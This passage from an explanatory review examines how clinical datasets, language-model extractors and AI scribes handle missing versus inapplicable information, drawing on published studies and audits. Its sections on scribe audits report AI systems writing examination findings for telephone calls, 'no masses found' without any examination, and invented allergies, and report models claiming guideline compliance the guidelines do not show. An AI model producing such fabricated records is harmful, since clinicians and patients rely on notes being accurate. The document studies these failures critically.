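4. They compared ways of handling the new gaps, first by how closely the filled-in values matched the complete table, then by how well a model could predict whether a child would be successfully off the tube 12 hours later. They repeated the exercise for blood pressure four hours later.

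Carrying the last value forward came closest to the complete table and generally gave the best predictions. This was partly because the researchers had filled the original gaps similarly, but the method still did best on measured values. Trees that handled empty cells themselves, by sending them down the branch that most reduced training error, did nearly as well at predicting when a child would come off the tube. The number of missing values mattered more than which of Rubin's mechanisms had produced them.

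Filling in the average reproduced the missing values least accurately, but the tree models predicted the breathing-tube outcome almost as well with it as with the best method. Digitale and colleagues suggest that a constant filler creates a pattern that machine learning can exploit. If every empty cell is filled with the same number, the model can use that number as a hidden missing-value indicator, even though it is false for nearly every patient who receives it.

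The study also treated an inapplicable item, the Glasgow Coma Scale total, as missing. This total was one of the 99 variables and was empty in 46% of the periods. Every child had a breathing tube throughout, so under the scale's guidance none of them had a valid total. The recorded totals must have depended on some convention for scoring the verbal part. The researchers estimated a total for every period without one and judged the methods partly by how well they recovered the total.

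### When ordering a test is itself a clue

Sun and colleagues counted how often doctors had ordered each test for patients who later deteriorated and for those who did not.

| Test | Ordered for patients who did not deteriorate | Ordered for patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity of arterial blood | 11.8% | 52.9% |
| Lactate | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| Troponin, a marker of heart damage | 10.4% | 19.1% |

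By these figures, about 16,500 patients had a lactate test and 12.1% of them deteriorated, compared with 3.4% of the roughly 88,700 who never had one. A model can therefore assign more than three times as much risk to a tested patient as to an untested one without using the result. The decision to test reflects something a doctor or nurse noticed, perhaps the patient's colour or breathing, that the table does not contain.

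Many researchers deliberately use this clue. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 articles on the subject. In 24 of them, the proposed methods included missing-value indicators or summaries of how often staff took measurements.

The objection is that the clue depends on local habits. If the hospital starts testing everyone's lactate on admission, every patient will have the mark that used to go with a 12.1% risk, although the overall rate of deterioration is still 4.8%. A model that relies on the mark will then raise far too many alarms. The same can happen when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere.

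Digitale and colleagues left missing-value indicators out of their study for this reason. But even without an indicator, trees that handle empty cells themselves can still learn from which values are missing, as can models whose empty cells are filled with a constant. Digitale and colleagues advise hospitals that use such trees to monitor the pattern of missing data and check whether changes in it affect the predictions.

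Missing and inapplicable values are worth flagging separately because the second flag is a more stable predictor when hospital practice changes. Whether a lactate result is missing depends on ordering habits, which a new policy can change quickly. Whether the verbal response applies depends on the breathing tube, which prevents the patient from speaking under any policy. With separate flags, a hospital can drop or retrain the less stable one and keep the other. The more stable flag still needs checking, because if doctors start to intubate patients who are less ill, the tube will indicate a lower risk than it used to.

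### What average accuracy can hide

Most of these experiments judge a method by the average quality of its predictions, which can improve even when the model handles inapplicable items worse. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have breathing tubes.

| | Correct without a tube (of 950) | Correct with a tube (of 50) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 760 | 45 | 80.5% |
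| Model B | 779 | 30 | 80.9% |

Model B scores better in the last column, so a researcher who reports only that column will recommend it, even though it makes four times as many mistakes on the patients with tubes.

Even separate results for patients with tubes would not show whether a model had learned that the verbal item did not apply, because a false entry can still help to predict deaths, as with the coma scores. The NANO experiments do not show this either, because Leng and colleagues scored the networks only on cells that had a value and did not have them predict whether an item applied. A network could score well on those cells and still give a number when used to predict how many days ago the bank had last called Ana.

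## Language models compared with human coders on clinical records

Much of what a hospital knows about a patient is in free-text notes. Researchers increasingly use language models to turn these notes into tables that a predictive model can read. To check the result, they usually compare it with the work of human coders:

1. They choose the items, such as cough or diabetes, and the labels allowed for each, such as "present", "absent" and "not recorded".
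2. People read a sample of notes and give every item one of these labels.
3. The model labels the same notes, and the researchers count how often its labels match.

The model is scored against the coders' labels, so the comparison can reveal only errors that those labels can capture. If coders may write only "present" or "absent", they have to pick one even for a symptom that the doctor never mentioned, and a model that makes the same guess counts as correct.

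### Finding the "no" in a sentence

Early search programs had a cruder problem. They matched words, so a search for patients with chest pain also returned everyone whose doctor had written "no chest pain". Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, tackled this with a short set of rules called NegEx, which handles one sentence at a time:

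1. It marks every finding or disease that appears in a standard medical vocabulary.
2. It sets aside phrases that only look like negations, such as "not ruled out" or "gram-negative" (a type of bacteria).
3. It searches for a real negation phrase, such as "no" or "without", and marks a finding as negated if at most five words separate the two.

Three doctors labelled 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences as present, absent or ambiguous. NegEx identified 267 of the 343 findings they had marked absent, and wrongly marked 49 others as absent. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of its correct negations.

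The five-word window is crude. In one of the researchers' own examples, a chest X-ray "showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), so the rule as they describe it would negate the tachycardia as well as the infiltrates. Rules have nonetheless remained common. Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, reviewed 226 studies from 2014 to early 2024 and found that 112 used rules, though only 27 relied on them alone.

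A finding can also appear without a "no" and still not be the patient's, as in "Her mother has breast cancer." *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended NegEx to conditions that are in the past, hypothetical or someone else's. Researchers call such categories assertion classes. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests for language models, includes a task from a 2010 research challenge with six classes: present, absent, possible, conditional (only in certain circumstances), hypothetical, and not associated with the patient. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) instructs a model to use five, leaving out "conditional".

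Ignoring classes other than "present", such as "absent" and "possible", causes many errors. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering on hospital records, covers 43 patients whose records yielded 3,943 links to clinical facts. Of these, 618 (15.7%) were something other than "present", including 442 that were "absent". Physicians checked a sample and agreed with the automatic classifier on 50 of the 51 mentions it had called "absent". Most of the classifier's errors involved hedged wording in the records. It tended to choose "possible" near words like "likely" where physicians read "present".

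Recognizing a plainly written "no" is therefore no longer the main difficulty. But assertion classes apply only to things a doctor mentioned. If a record doesn't mention chest pain, NegEx has nothing to classify, and whoever builds the table must decide what to put in the chest pain cell.

### What coders do when "unmentioned" is not allowed

A 2008 challenge from i2b2, a US research programme, shows how much that decision matters. Doctors judged from discharge summaries whether patients had obesity or any of 15 related diseases. The labels were present, absent, questionable and unmentioned (*Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data*, 2009). The doctors based their "textual" judgments strictly on what the summary stated. In separate "intuitive" judgments, they inferred the patient's condition and could not use "unmentioned". *Clinical text classification with rule-based features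 and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019) gives the counts for the training records.

| Label | Textual judgments | Intuitive judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 3,208 | 3,267 |
| Absent | 87 | 7,362 |
| Questionable | 39 | 26 |
| Unmentioned | 8,296 | Not allowed |

The number of "present" labels hardly changed, but there were 85 times as many "absent" labels, most of which may well be right. A specialist who reads a whole discharge summary and finds no mention of gout or of any drug for it can reasonably conclude that the patient does not have it. But the label then records a doctor's inference rather than a bedside check.

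A model trained on such labels learns to treat an unmentioned finding as "no", and may do the same in settings where that is much less accurate. *Management and documentation of pneumonia* shows how documentation can vary by setting. Staff had recorded the breathing rate for 24% of 120 primary-care patients and 83% of 120 emergency patients.

### Blank cells and negated captions in X-ray models

Collections of chest X-rays have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In 2019, Stanford researchers released CheXpert, a set of more than 220,000 chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. For each of 14 observations, the program entered 1 for positive, 0 for negative and −1 for uncertain, and left the cell blank if the report did not mention the observation.

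People who train models on these files often replace the blanks with 0, which turns "the radiologist did not mention a fracture" into "no fracture". This is the closed-world assumption again. It is defensible because radiologists usually mention a serious abnormality when they see one, but less so when a doctor ordered the X-ray only to check the position of a tube and the radiologist wrote one line about it. The alternative is to exclude blank cells from training, but this leaves few negative examples for findings that radiologists rarely rule out.

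Models that match pictures with text also have trouble with negation. NegBench, a test set that Kumail Alhamoud and others published in 2025, includes ordinary photographs, videos and medical images. In one task the model chooses the caption that fits a picture, and some captions state that an object is missing. CLIP-type models, which learn from pictures paired with captions, often did no better than chance. A likely reason is that captions usually describe what is in a picture and seldom mention what is missing. The models improved with further training on captions that contained negations. Chat models that accept images work differently and may do better.

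### Cough in 2,000 Dutch records

Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, used the notes of 2,000 patients aged 40 or over with a chest infection who had seen a GP in the Utrecht region. Human coders had labelled nine signs and symptoms in each note as present, absent or not reported, so those a note didn't mention were not counted as absent.

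The GPs recorded a cough in 75.4% of patients (1,508), the absence of one in 1.4% (28), and nothing about a cough in the other 23.2% (464). If a programmer treats a missing mention as "no", the share of patients labelled as having no cough rises from 1.4% to 24.6% (492), and 94% of those labels come from notes that do not mention a cough.

These notes can't establish the true share of patients without a cough. It could be anywhere from 1.4%, if all 464 patients whose GP didn't mention cough had one, to 24.6%, if none did. Treating an unmentioned cough as absent gives the highest figure in that range. Of the patients whose GP did mention cough, 98.2% had one. If the same were true of the other 464, only about 8 of them had no cough, and the true share would be 1.8%. It is probably somewhat higher, since a GP has less reason to mention a symptom that the patient does not have.

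The distortion varies greatly from item to item. All figures in the next table are percentages of the 2,000 patients.

| Sign or symptom | Recorded present | Recorded absent | Not recorded | "Absent" if silence means no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 75.4 | 1.4 | 23.2 | 24.6 |
| Sputum (phlegm) | 23.4 | 2.8 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| Chills | 4.6 | 0.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Looking ill | 10.7 | 19.6 | 69.7 | 89.3 |
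| Crackles in the lungs | 23.2 | 61.1 | 15.7 | 76.8 |

The GPs had listened for crackles and ruled them out in 61.1% of patients, but had ruled out sputum in only 2.8%. The two findings still look almost identical in the last column, so an aid that receives only that column cannot distinguish a finding the GP checked for and ruled out from one the GP never asked about.

Spiero and colleagues tested two small Dutch language models, MedRoBERTa.nl and RobBERT, which a hospital can run on its own computers. They trained each model on up to 1,600 labelled notes and tested it on another 400, rotating the notes over five rounds. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (for example, the share of a model's "absent" labels that are right) with recall (the share of true "absent" cases that it finds). MedRoBERTa.nl scored 0.74 out of 1 and RobBERT 0.69, averaged equally over the three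 labels and then over the nine items. Both did worse on symptoms that GPs rarely reported, such as chills and confusion.

Weighting the labels equally matters here. Suppose a model labels cough correctly for every patient except the 28 with a recorded absence, whom it labels "not recorded". It labels 98.6% of patients correctly, but its F1 for "absent" is 0, which lowers the average across the three labels to 0.66. Even this measure is unreliable for rare labels, since a test set of 400 notes would contain only five or six recorded absences of cough.

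The researchers also tried giving the models instructions and one to three examples instead of training them on the labels. The average F1 fell to 0.08 because, for most items, the models gave every note the same label. The researchers had attached a text generator to models that were not built for conversation, so this result is a poor guide to how current chat models would perform.

### Cyclists without helmets

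An older study, *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients* (Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2024), shows how badly a chat model could handle a written "no". In late 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 a file of 54,569 short emergency notes about injuries involving bicycles, scooters and similar devices, and asked it to label each patient as wearing a helmet, not wearing one, or unknown. They mainly compared its labels with the results of a text search for phrases they had collected by hand, because people had coded only 400 of the notes.

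With a simple instruction, ChatGPT labelled 4,072 of the 5,980 patients without helmets as wearing one. These included 1,594 whose notes contained "unhelmeted" and 543 with "w/o helmet". It also applied this label to 995 patients whom the text search had classed as unknown, 454 of them with the entry "helmet ns", short for "not specified". In nearly all the errors, ChatGPT labelled a patient as wearing a helmet, as if the word "helmet" alone were enough for that label.

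Overall agreement was still 90.7%, because four in five notes never mentioned helmets or left their use unclear, and those were easy to label. But the labels would have been useless for road safety research. Among patients with a known helmet status, helmet use was 46% according to the text search and 84% according to ChatGPT's labels.

With a longer instruction that included sample phrases, ChatGPT made different mistakes, labelling 4,550 helmeted patients as unknown, including many whose notes contained "helmeted" or "wearing a helmet". It matched the text search almost perfectly only when the researchers supplied their entire list of phrases, which had taken about four hours to compile. When they repeated that instruction on four other days, ChatGPT again labelled about 2,900 unhelmeted patients as helmeted in three of the sessions. Its labels were identical across those three sessions,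 so it may have been writing a small search program each time instead of reading the notes.

The 400 notes that people coded came from the successful first session with the full list, so this check shows only how the system performed when a session went well. ChatGPT and the text search each made six errors on those notes. Current models are far more capable than the one tested.

### Absences that doctors never write down

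Some absences are too rare in the text for a model to learn. At Rennes University Hospital in France, Dong, Delange and colleagues labelled 12,119 sentences for six conditions as present, absent or unknown, with "former" added for smoking (*A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, 2026).

| Condition | Present | Absent | Former | Unknown |
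|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 721 | 253 | 504 | 10,641 |
| Heart failure | 229 | 258 | – | 11,632 |
| High blood pressure | 1,401 | 38 | – | 10,680 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 388 | 1 | – | 11,730 |
| Family history of cancer | 7 | 1 | – | 12,111 |

Doctors who suspect heart failure often write that they have ruled it out. Doctors rarely write that a patient does not have COPD, a chronic lung disease, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, systematically recording absences would mean listing every condition the patient lacks. The researchers had only one example of a recorded absence for COPD and one for family history of cancer, so they could not train or test a model to recognise either absence. The extractors for those two items could only separate "present" from "unknown".

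F1 scores tended to be higher for labels with more example sentences. After training on the sentences, CamemBERT, a French language model, averaged 0.98 for the presence of high blood pressure and 0.85 for its absence. Handwritten rules did better than the trained model on family history of cancer (0.94 against 0.73), but there were only seven positive sentences, so neither figure is reliable. Negation still caused occasional errors. In one note that listed heart disease, high blood pressure and "DT2 non traité" (untreated type 2 diabetes), the model applied the "non" to the diabetes and labelled it absent.

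The "former" label prevents a common loss of information. With only "present" and "absent", a woman who quit last year after 30 years of smoking would get the same label as either current smokers or people who have never smoked. The "unknown" label is too broad. It covers both sentences unrelated to the condition and sentences in which the doctor expressed uncertainty, so it merges "not recorded" with "recorded as unknown".

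### What a two-way label hides

Other researchers give their coders only two choices. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the notes of 329 patients at a university hospital in Brazil. Human reviewers entered 1 for each condition that was present and 0 for each that was absent or not mentioned. The researchers acknowledged that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and called this shortcut common.

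The best model, Qwen-32B, had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on heart patients and 0.91 on patients with infections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of 1s and the share of 0s that a model gets right. A correct 0 counts the same whether the record says "denies fever" or never mentions fever, so the score doesn't measure how well a model separates the two. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers corrected some of the reviewers' labels after looking at where the models disagreed with them.

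One of their cases shows that even a written "no" can mislead. A doctor had noted "nega DM", meaning that the patient denied having diabetes, but the same record showed long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood test result typical of the disease. Two models labelled the patient as not diabetic, and three, including Qwen-32B, as diabetic. The patient probably does have diabetes, although "not diabetic" matches the doctor's note. A table could record both answers, with one column for what the doctor wrote and another for what the evidence suggests.

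A much larger comparison has the same limitation. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) ran 46 models on 380 notes from two US hospitals, asking about 29 conditions one at a time. Human readers had answered each question "yes" or "no". The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 of 72.5%, slightly ahead of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These three models date from 2024, so newer ones may well score higher.

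By the researchers' counts, 9,354 of the 11,020 human answers (85%) were "no". The published data do not show how many of these were based on a doctor's statement and how many on the lack of any mention. The scoring also did not reward models for pointing out the difference. The models replied in free text, which another language model converted to "yes" or "no". The researchers left out refusals and replies that could not be converted, and in a second analysis counted them as mistakes, so a model would have gained nothing by declining to answer because the doctor had never mentioned the condition.

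Two-way labels ("yes" or "no") are adequate for some purposes. A researcher looking for 500 patients with diabetes for a study needs reliable "yes" labels and can ignore the rest. Two-way labels are unsafe when someone will act on a "no", as with a list of allergies.

### The missing label

None of these studies gave coders a "not applicable" label. This does little harm for many of the items, such as diabetes, which every patient either has or does not have. It causes problems for items that depend on something else, such as the colour of phlegm, which applies only to patients who bring some up, or the year a patient quit smoking, which applies only to former smokers.

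Suppose a cyclist knocks down a woman who is walking to work, and her emergency note is included in a study of helmet use. Coding her as "not wearing a helmet" is true, but it groups her with riders who took a risk. "Unknown" would group her with riders whose helmet use could be checked with a phone call. Two careful coders may still both choose "not wearing", and a model that copies them will be scored as correct even though the right label is "not applicable".

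Dong and colleagues come close to a solution with their smoking model, which they used to pick out the reports about smokers from a set of 300. Later steps could then extract details such as smoking duration from only those reports. This works like a skip rule and prevents a model from generating a smoking history for someone who has none. As with any skip rule, the table should also record why the skipped cells are empty.

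These comparisons therefore do not measure how often a language model enters "absent" or "normal" for an item that does not apply, or how often it wrongly decides that an item does not apply. They also do not measure how well people agree on which items are inapplicable, and without that figure nobody can say what score a model should reach. Reanalysing the published labels would not provide these figures, because the coders would have to reread the notes with a "not applicable" label available.

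## Audits of AI-written notes and completed checklists

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs. The draft usually follows a template. The product studied in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* could write the history, physical examination, assessment and plan. The template has a place for examination findings even when the recording contains none.

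The doctor in such a recording may have examined the patient without describing it aloud, in which case the findings exist and the doctor can add them. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* wanted scribes to capture the examination better without their having to narrate it, which one of them found awkward. Alternatively, there may have been no examination, for example because the patient was on the telephone. The examination section is for what the clinician saw and felt, so it does not apply to a telephone call, even if the patient has a lump.

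### Examinations over the telephone

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings with actors or existing research transcripts, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes, which the researchers checked in three steps:

1. An AI model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
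2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies tried to refute each remaining candidate, and a third settled disagreements. 618 survived.

A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 survivors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate set. Survivors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%).

Forty-two of the 618 came from telephone consultations that the scribes had written up with examination findings. Many were repeats, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 13 distinct errors, which occurred in ten consultations and came from two of the three products. In one recording, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has a physical examination section that describes the rash.

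Most of these findings came from what the patient said, which the scribes had recorded as something the clinician observed. A later reader will trust "red rash on the forearm" more in the examination section than in the history, and may not check the forearm themselves.

Fox and colleagues give a count of these failures but no rate, because they could not tell how many of the other consultations had also taken place without an examination. If the ten were the only ones, at least one product failed in every such consultation, but if there were 50 in all, at least one failed in a fifth of them.

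The count is also probably low. The researchers told the reviewing models to reject a candidate error if they could defend doing so. The models kept only 18 of the 225 candidates from the search for this kind of error, compared with 37 of 115 for wrong doses and measurements. The two clinicians also saw 13 rejected candidates of various kinds and judged all of them to be real errors. When the researchers repeated the review on 115 notes with a more lenient instruction, the share of notes found to have an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

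The scribes filled other gaps in similar ways. One recorded a temperature that a patient had taken at home as a clinical measurement, and also got the number wrong, writing 13.7°C. Some notes said that patients denied symptoms nobody had asked about. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin when it should have recorded "asked but unknown". That error could have kept an important drug from someone having a heart attack. The researchers did not count how often the scribes correctly marked something as unknown, so the study shows that the scribes fill gaps but not how often.

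### "No masses found"

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Auditor General of Ontario, includes an example of an AI scribe recording a normal finding with nothing to support it. The auditor reviewed the results of a test that Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had run while choosing which scribes to approve for doctors to buy. Every bidder received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its product had written. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings.

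All 20 approved products made mistakes. Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. The fabrications included referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and the statement "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses.

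A doctor in a real clinic might have felt for lumps without saying so, but the simulation consisted only of the recording, so no examination supported the statement. A doctor who read it later could decide that the patient did not need a scan. The auditor does not report how many of the nine products generated a statement like this. The figures count products, not notes, so "nine of 20" does not mean that 45% of notes contained a fabrication.

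If anything, the test favoured the bidders. They ran the recordings through their products on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points. The pass mark was 371 overall, with no minimum for accuracy, so Supply Ontario could have approved a product that scored zero for accuracy. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the products are not the latest.

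The auditor recommended that the software make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the government has said it has already acted on some of the audit's recommendations.

Confirmation works only if the doctor remembers the consultation. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, interviewed doctors during a trial at an Australian hospital. One doctor could not recall a conversation well enough to check a long passage in the note, and said, "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened". Automatic checks against the transcript could help. Fox and colleagues report that AI checkers can usually distinguish a note with added or altered content from a clean one, but do little better than chance when something is missing. An invented examination is added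 content, so it should be one of the easier errors to catch.

### What the error rates count

In the Australian trial, 100 clinicians had access to an AI scribe for 16 weeks and used it in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% (about 20 people) reported seeing invented details in its notes, and a fifth of those said this happened frequently. The details included smoking status, weight, blood pressure, drug allergies and living arrangements that nobody had discussed, all of which should have been entered as "not recorded".

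The 47% is a share of clinicians, so it is a poor guide to the share of notes with false entries. A clinician who noticed one false entry in 16 weeks counts the same as one who noticed one every day, and a clinician who signed false entries without noticing them is not included in the 47%. The trial's other evidence was favourable. A senior clinician gave 18 of the scribe's notes an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, so it could also miss false entries that they did not notice.

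For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had language models write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors for each sentence. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcript, and 84 of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The models also left out 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Fox and colleagues describe the study as affiliated with a vendor of note-writing software.

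Because notes averaged 29 sentences, a 1.47% rate of false sentences can still affect a large share of notes. If each of the 191 false sentences was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one. The share was smaller if some notes contained more than one.

Like average accuracy, a rate per sentence can hide a complete failure on items that do not apply. Suppose ten of the 450 consultations had been telephone calls, and the model had added one invented examination finding to each of those ten notes. It would have failed on every telephone call, but the overall rate would have risen by less than 0.08 percentage points.

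The instructions told the models to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where the transcript had no information. A later version also told them to drop any section without information and to mark the status of a medical problem as "unknown" if nobody had stated it. With the later version, serious hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one, and serious omissions fell from 24 to ten. The numbers are small and the researchers changed several things at once, so the new options may not explain the improvement. "[NOT MENTIONED]" also doesn't distinguish an examination whose findings nobody said aloud from a telephone call with no physical examination. One of the prompts told the model to "Always document if drug allergies are present or not", which left it no correct entry when nobody had asked the patient about allergies.

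The published hallucination rates cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, range from 1.47% to 61.6%. They vary partly because researchers define hallucination differently, as Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Beyond human ears*. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a reasonable medical inference is not a fabrication. Fox and colleagues report that this change of definition cut the share of flagged results on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

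The narrower definition is sensible for a diagnosis that follows from the symptoms but risky for examination findings. If a patient mentions no lumps and the doctor doesn't examine her, "no masses found" may well be a reasonable guess about her body, but it falsely implies that the doctor checked. An audit that accepts such guesses will miss this error.

### A checklist with both answers

Some checklists for judging medical research already separate the two kinds of gap. RoB 2, published by the Cochrane research network, helps reviewers judge whether flaws in a randomised trial could have biased its results. It has 22 questions in five groups, and the usual answer options are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information".

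In RoB 2, "no information" corresponds to "not recorded", for example when the trial's report does not say whether researchers hid the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrolled patients. "Not applicable" is an option for ten questions that depend on earlier answers. For example, RoB 2 asks whether patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment. If none of them did, the next question, which asks about departures from the planned treatment that arose because of the trial, is marked "not applicable", so the completed form shows that it was skipped because of an earlier answer.

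In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer these questions for ten trials of drugs for brittle bone disease. Its answers agreed with those of human reviewers with a weighted kappa of 0.778. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for answers that are close. Before calculating it, they coded "NA" as 999 and treated it as missing. They also expanded "NA" as "not available", although in RoB 2 it means "not applicable".

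Such a calculation normally drops an item if either rater's answer is missing. That removes the cases where the humans wrote "not applicable" and the model gave an answer, and the reverse, which are the two errors that matter most here. A made-up example with 100 questions, 20 of which do not apply, shows the effect on simple percentage agreement.

| Model | 80 questions that apply | 20 that do not | Agreement without "not applicable" | Agreement on all 100 |
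|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 right, 8 wrong | 20 marked "not applicable" | 72 of 80 (90%) | 92% |
| B | 72 right, 8 wrong | 20 answered "no" | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72% |
| C | 72 right, 8 marked "not applicable" | 20 marked "not applicable" | 72 of 72 (100%) | 92% |

Models A and B get the same score, even though B gave an answer to every question that had none. Model C gets a perfect score by writing "not applicable" on the questions it would have got wrong.

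Li and colleagues kept "no information" but placed it halfway between "yes" and "no" on the scale. A model that answers "probably yes" when the report gives no information is therefore only a quarter of the scale away from the right answer and gets most of the credit. GPT-4o made this kind of error, often answering "yes" to questions about randomisation because the report used the term "prospective RCT" or came from a well-known hospital, even when it did not describe how the researchers had concealed the allocation.

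The human ratings had a related problem. Some of the ten trials had no control group, so there was no random allocation to assess. The reviewers adapted the questions for these trials, then rated four of the ten at low risk of bias in every group of questions, including three that had no control group. Someone who reads "low risk" next to randomisation will probably assume that the researchers randomised patients properly.

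### Merging "unclear" with another answer

Researchers can also lose the distinction by merging categories. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, tested ChatGPT on 75 trials with the older version of Cochrane's tool, which rates the risk of bias as low, unclear or high. The table compares ChatGPT's overall ratings with those human reviewers had published.

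| Human rating | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: unclear | ChatGPT: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (12 trials) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear (10 trials) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High (53 trials) | 12 | 13 | 28 |

The ratings matched for 38 trials (50.7%). Agreement rose to 64.0% when the researchers merged "low" with "unclear", and to 70.7% when they merged "unclear" with "high". They had planned both comparisons because people tend to overuse the middle category. But the first merger treats ChatGPT's rating as correct in the five trials that it rated low-risk and humans rated unclear. In those trials, ChatGPT may have mistaken missing information for good practice. Some of the disagreement arose because ChatGPT received only the methods section of each trial, while the human reviewers could use the full report and other documents.

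The prompt also let ChatGPT answer "insufficient information" for any part of the assessment, but the rule for the overall rating did not mention that answer. A trial was low-risk if every part was rated low, unclear if at least one part was "unclear" and none was high, and "otherwise" high-risk. If ChatGPT applied this rule literally, a trial with six low ratings and one "insufficient information" would be high-risk. ChatGPT rated fewer trials high-risk than the humans did, so it probably did not apply the rule literally very often.

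### Credit for what a guideline leaves out

AGREE II, a checklist for judging clinical guidelines, has no "not applicable" answer. Appraisers score each of its 23 items from 1 to 7, and give a 1 if the guideline has no information on the item. A guideline that does not mention consulting patients therefore scores 1 for that item, even if its developers did consult them.

In *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026), Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues found two studies that compared language models with human appraisers on AGREE II. In both, the models gave higher scores on average. The gap was 12.5 percentage points across 28 guidelines in one study, and 22 to 60 points across 54 documents in the other, depending on the group of items. Altammami and colleagues report that models tended to "hallucinate compliance when details were missing", particularly on the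 items about who took part in writing the guideline.

That group has three items, so a single appraiser's total ranges from 3 to 21, and AGREE II converts it to a percentage of that 18-point range. If a model gives one item a 5 when the guideline is silent on it and the correct score is 1, the result rises by 4/18, or about 22 percentage points.

Higher average scores alone do not prove that models fill in missing details, because a model could score every item more leniently. In the study with the smaller gap, the model's score for an individual guideline typically fell between 31 points below the human score and 56 points above it, so the model sometimes gave the lower score. Comparing scores only on items the guideline does not address would separate invented compliance from general leniency.

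## Benchmarks of questions that rest on a false premise

An audit can show that a model fills gaps with invented findings, but it rarely shows how often, because nobody knows how many gaps there were. Benchmarks avoid this problem because researchers label in advance the questions that have no good direct answer, then count how many of those a model answers anyway. Few of the questions look like fields on a form, but many test whether a model notices that a question assumes something false, which it must also do when filling in a form.

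### Building and grading the questions

CREPE, a data set that Xinyan Yu and others published in 2023, contains questions that real users asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false presupposition.

Other benchmarks start with a sound question and introduce a flaw. For part of *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A problem about a baker who makes 40 loaves and sells 25 would become "How many loaves are left?" For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had language models edit either the question or its accompanying text, following a catalogue of 176 kinds of edit.

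How the questions are collected matters because their wording can reveal that something is wrong with them. SelfAware, another collection, takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that a simple program using only which words a question contained could tell the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.87. On CREPE, where both kinds come from the same forum, the same approach reached only 0.59. A high score on SelfAware may therefore depend more on recognizing vocabulary than on recognizing whether a question has an answer.

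Benchmarks also differ in what they count as unanswerable. The next table matches the categories of *AbstentionBench* and *RefusalBench* to the states of an item on a form.

| Category | Benchmark | Closest state of an item |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Both | Not applicable |
| Underspecified context, or missing information | Both | Not recorded |
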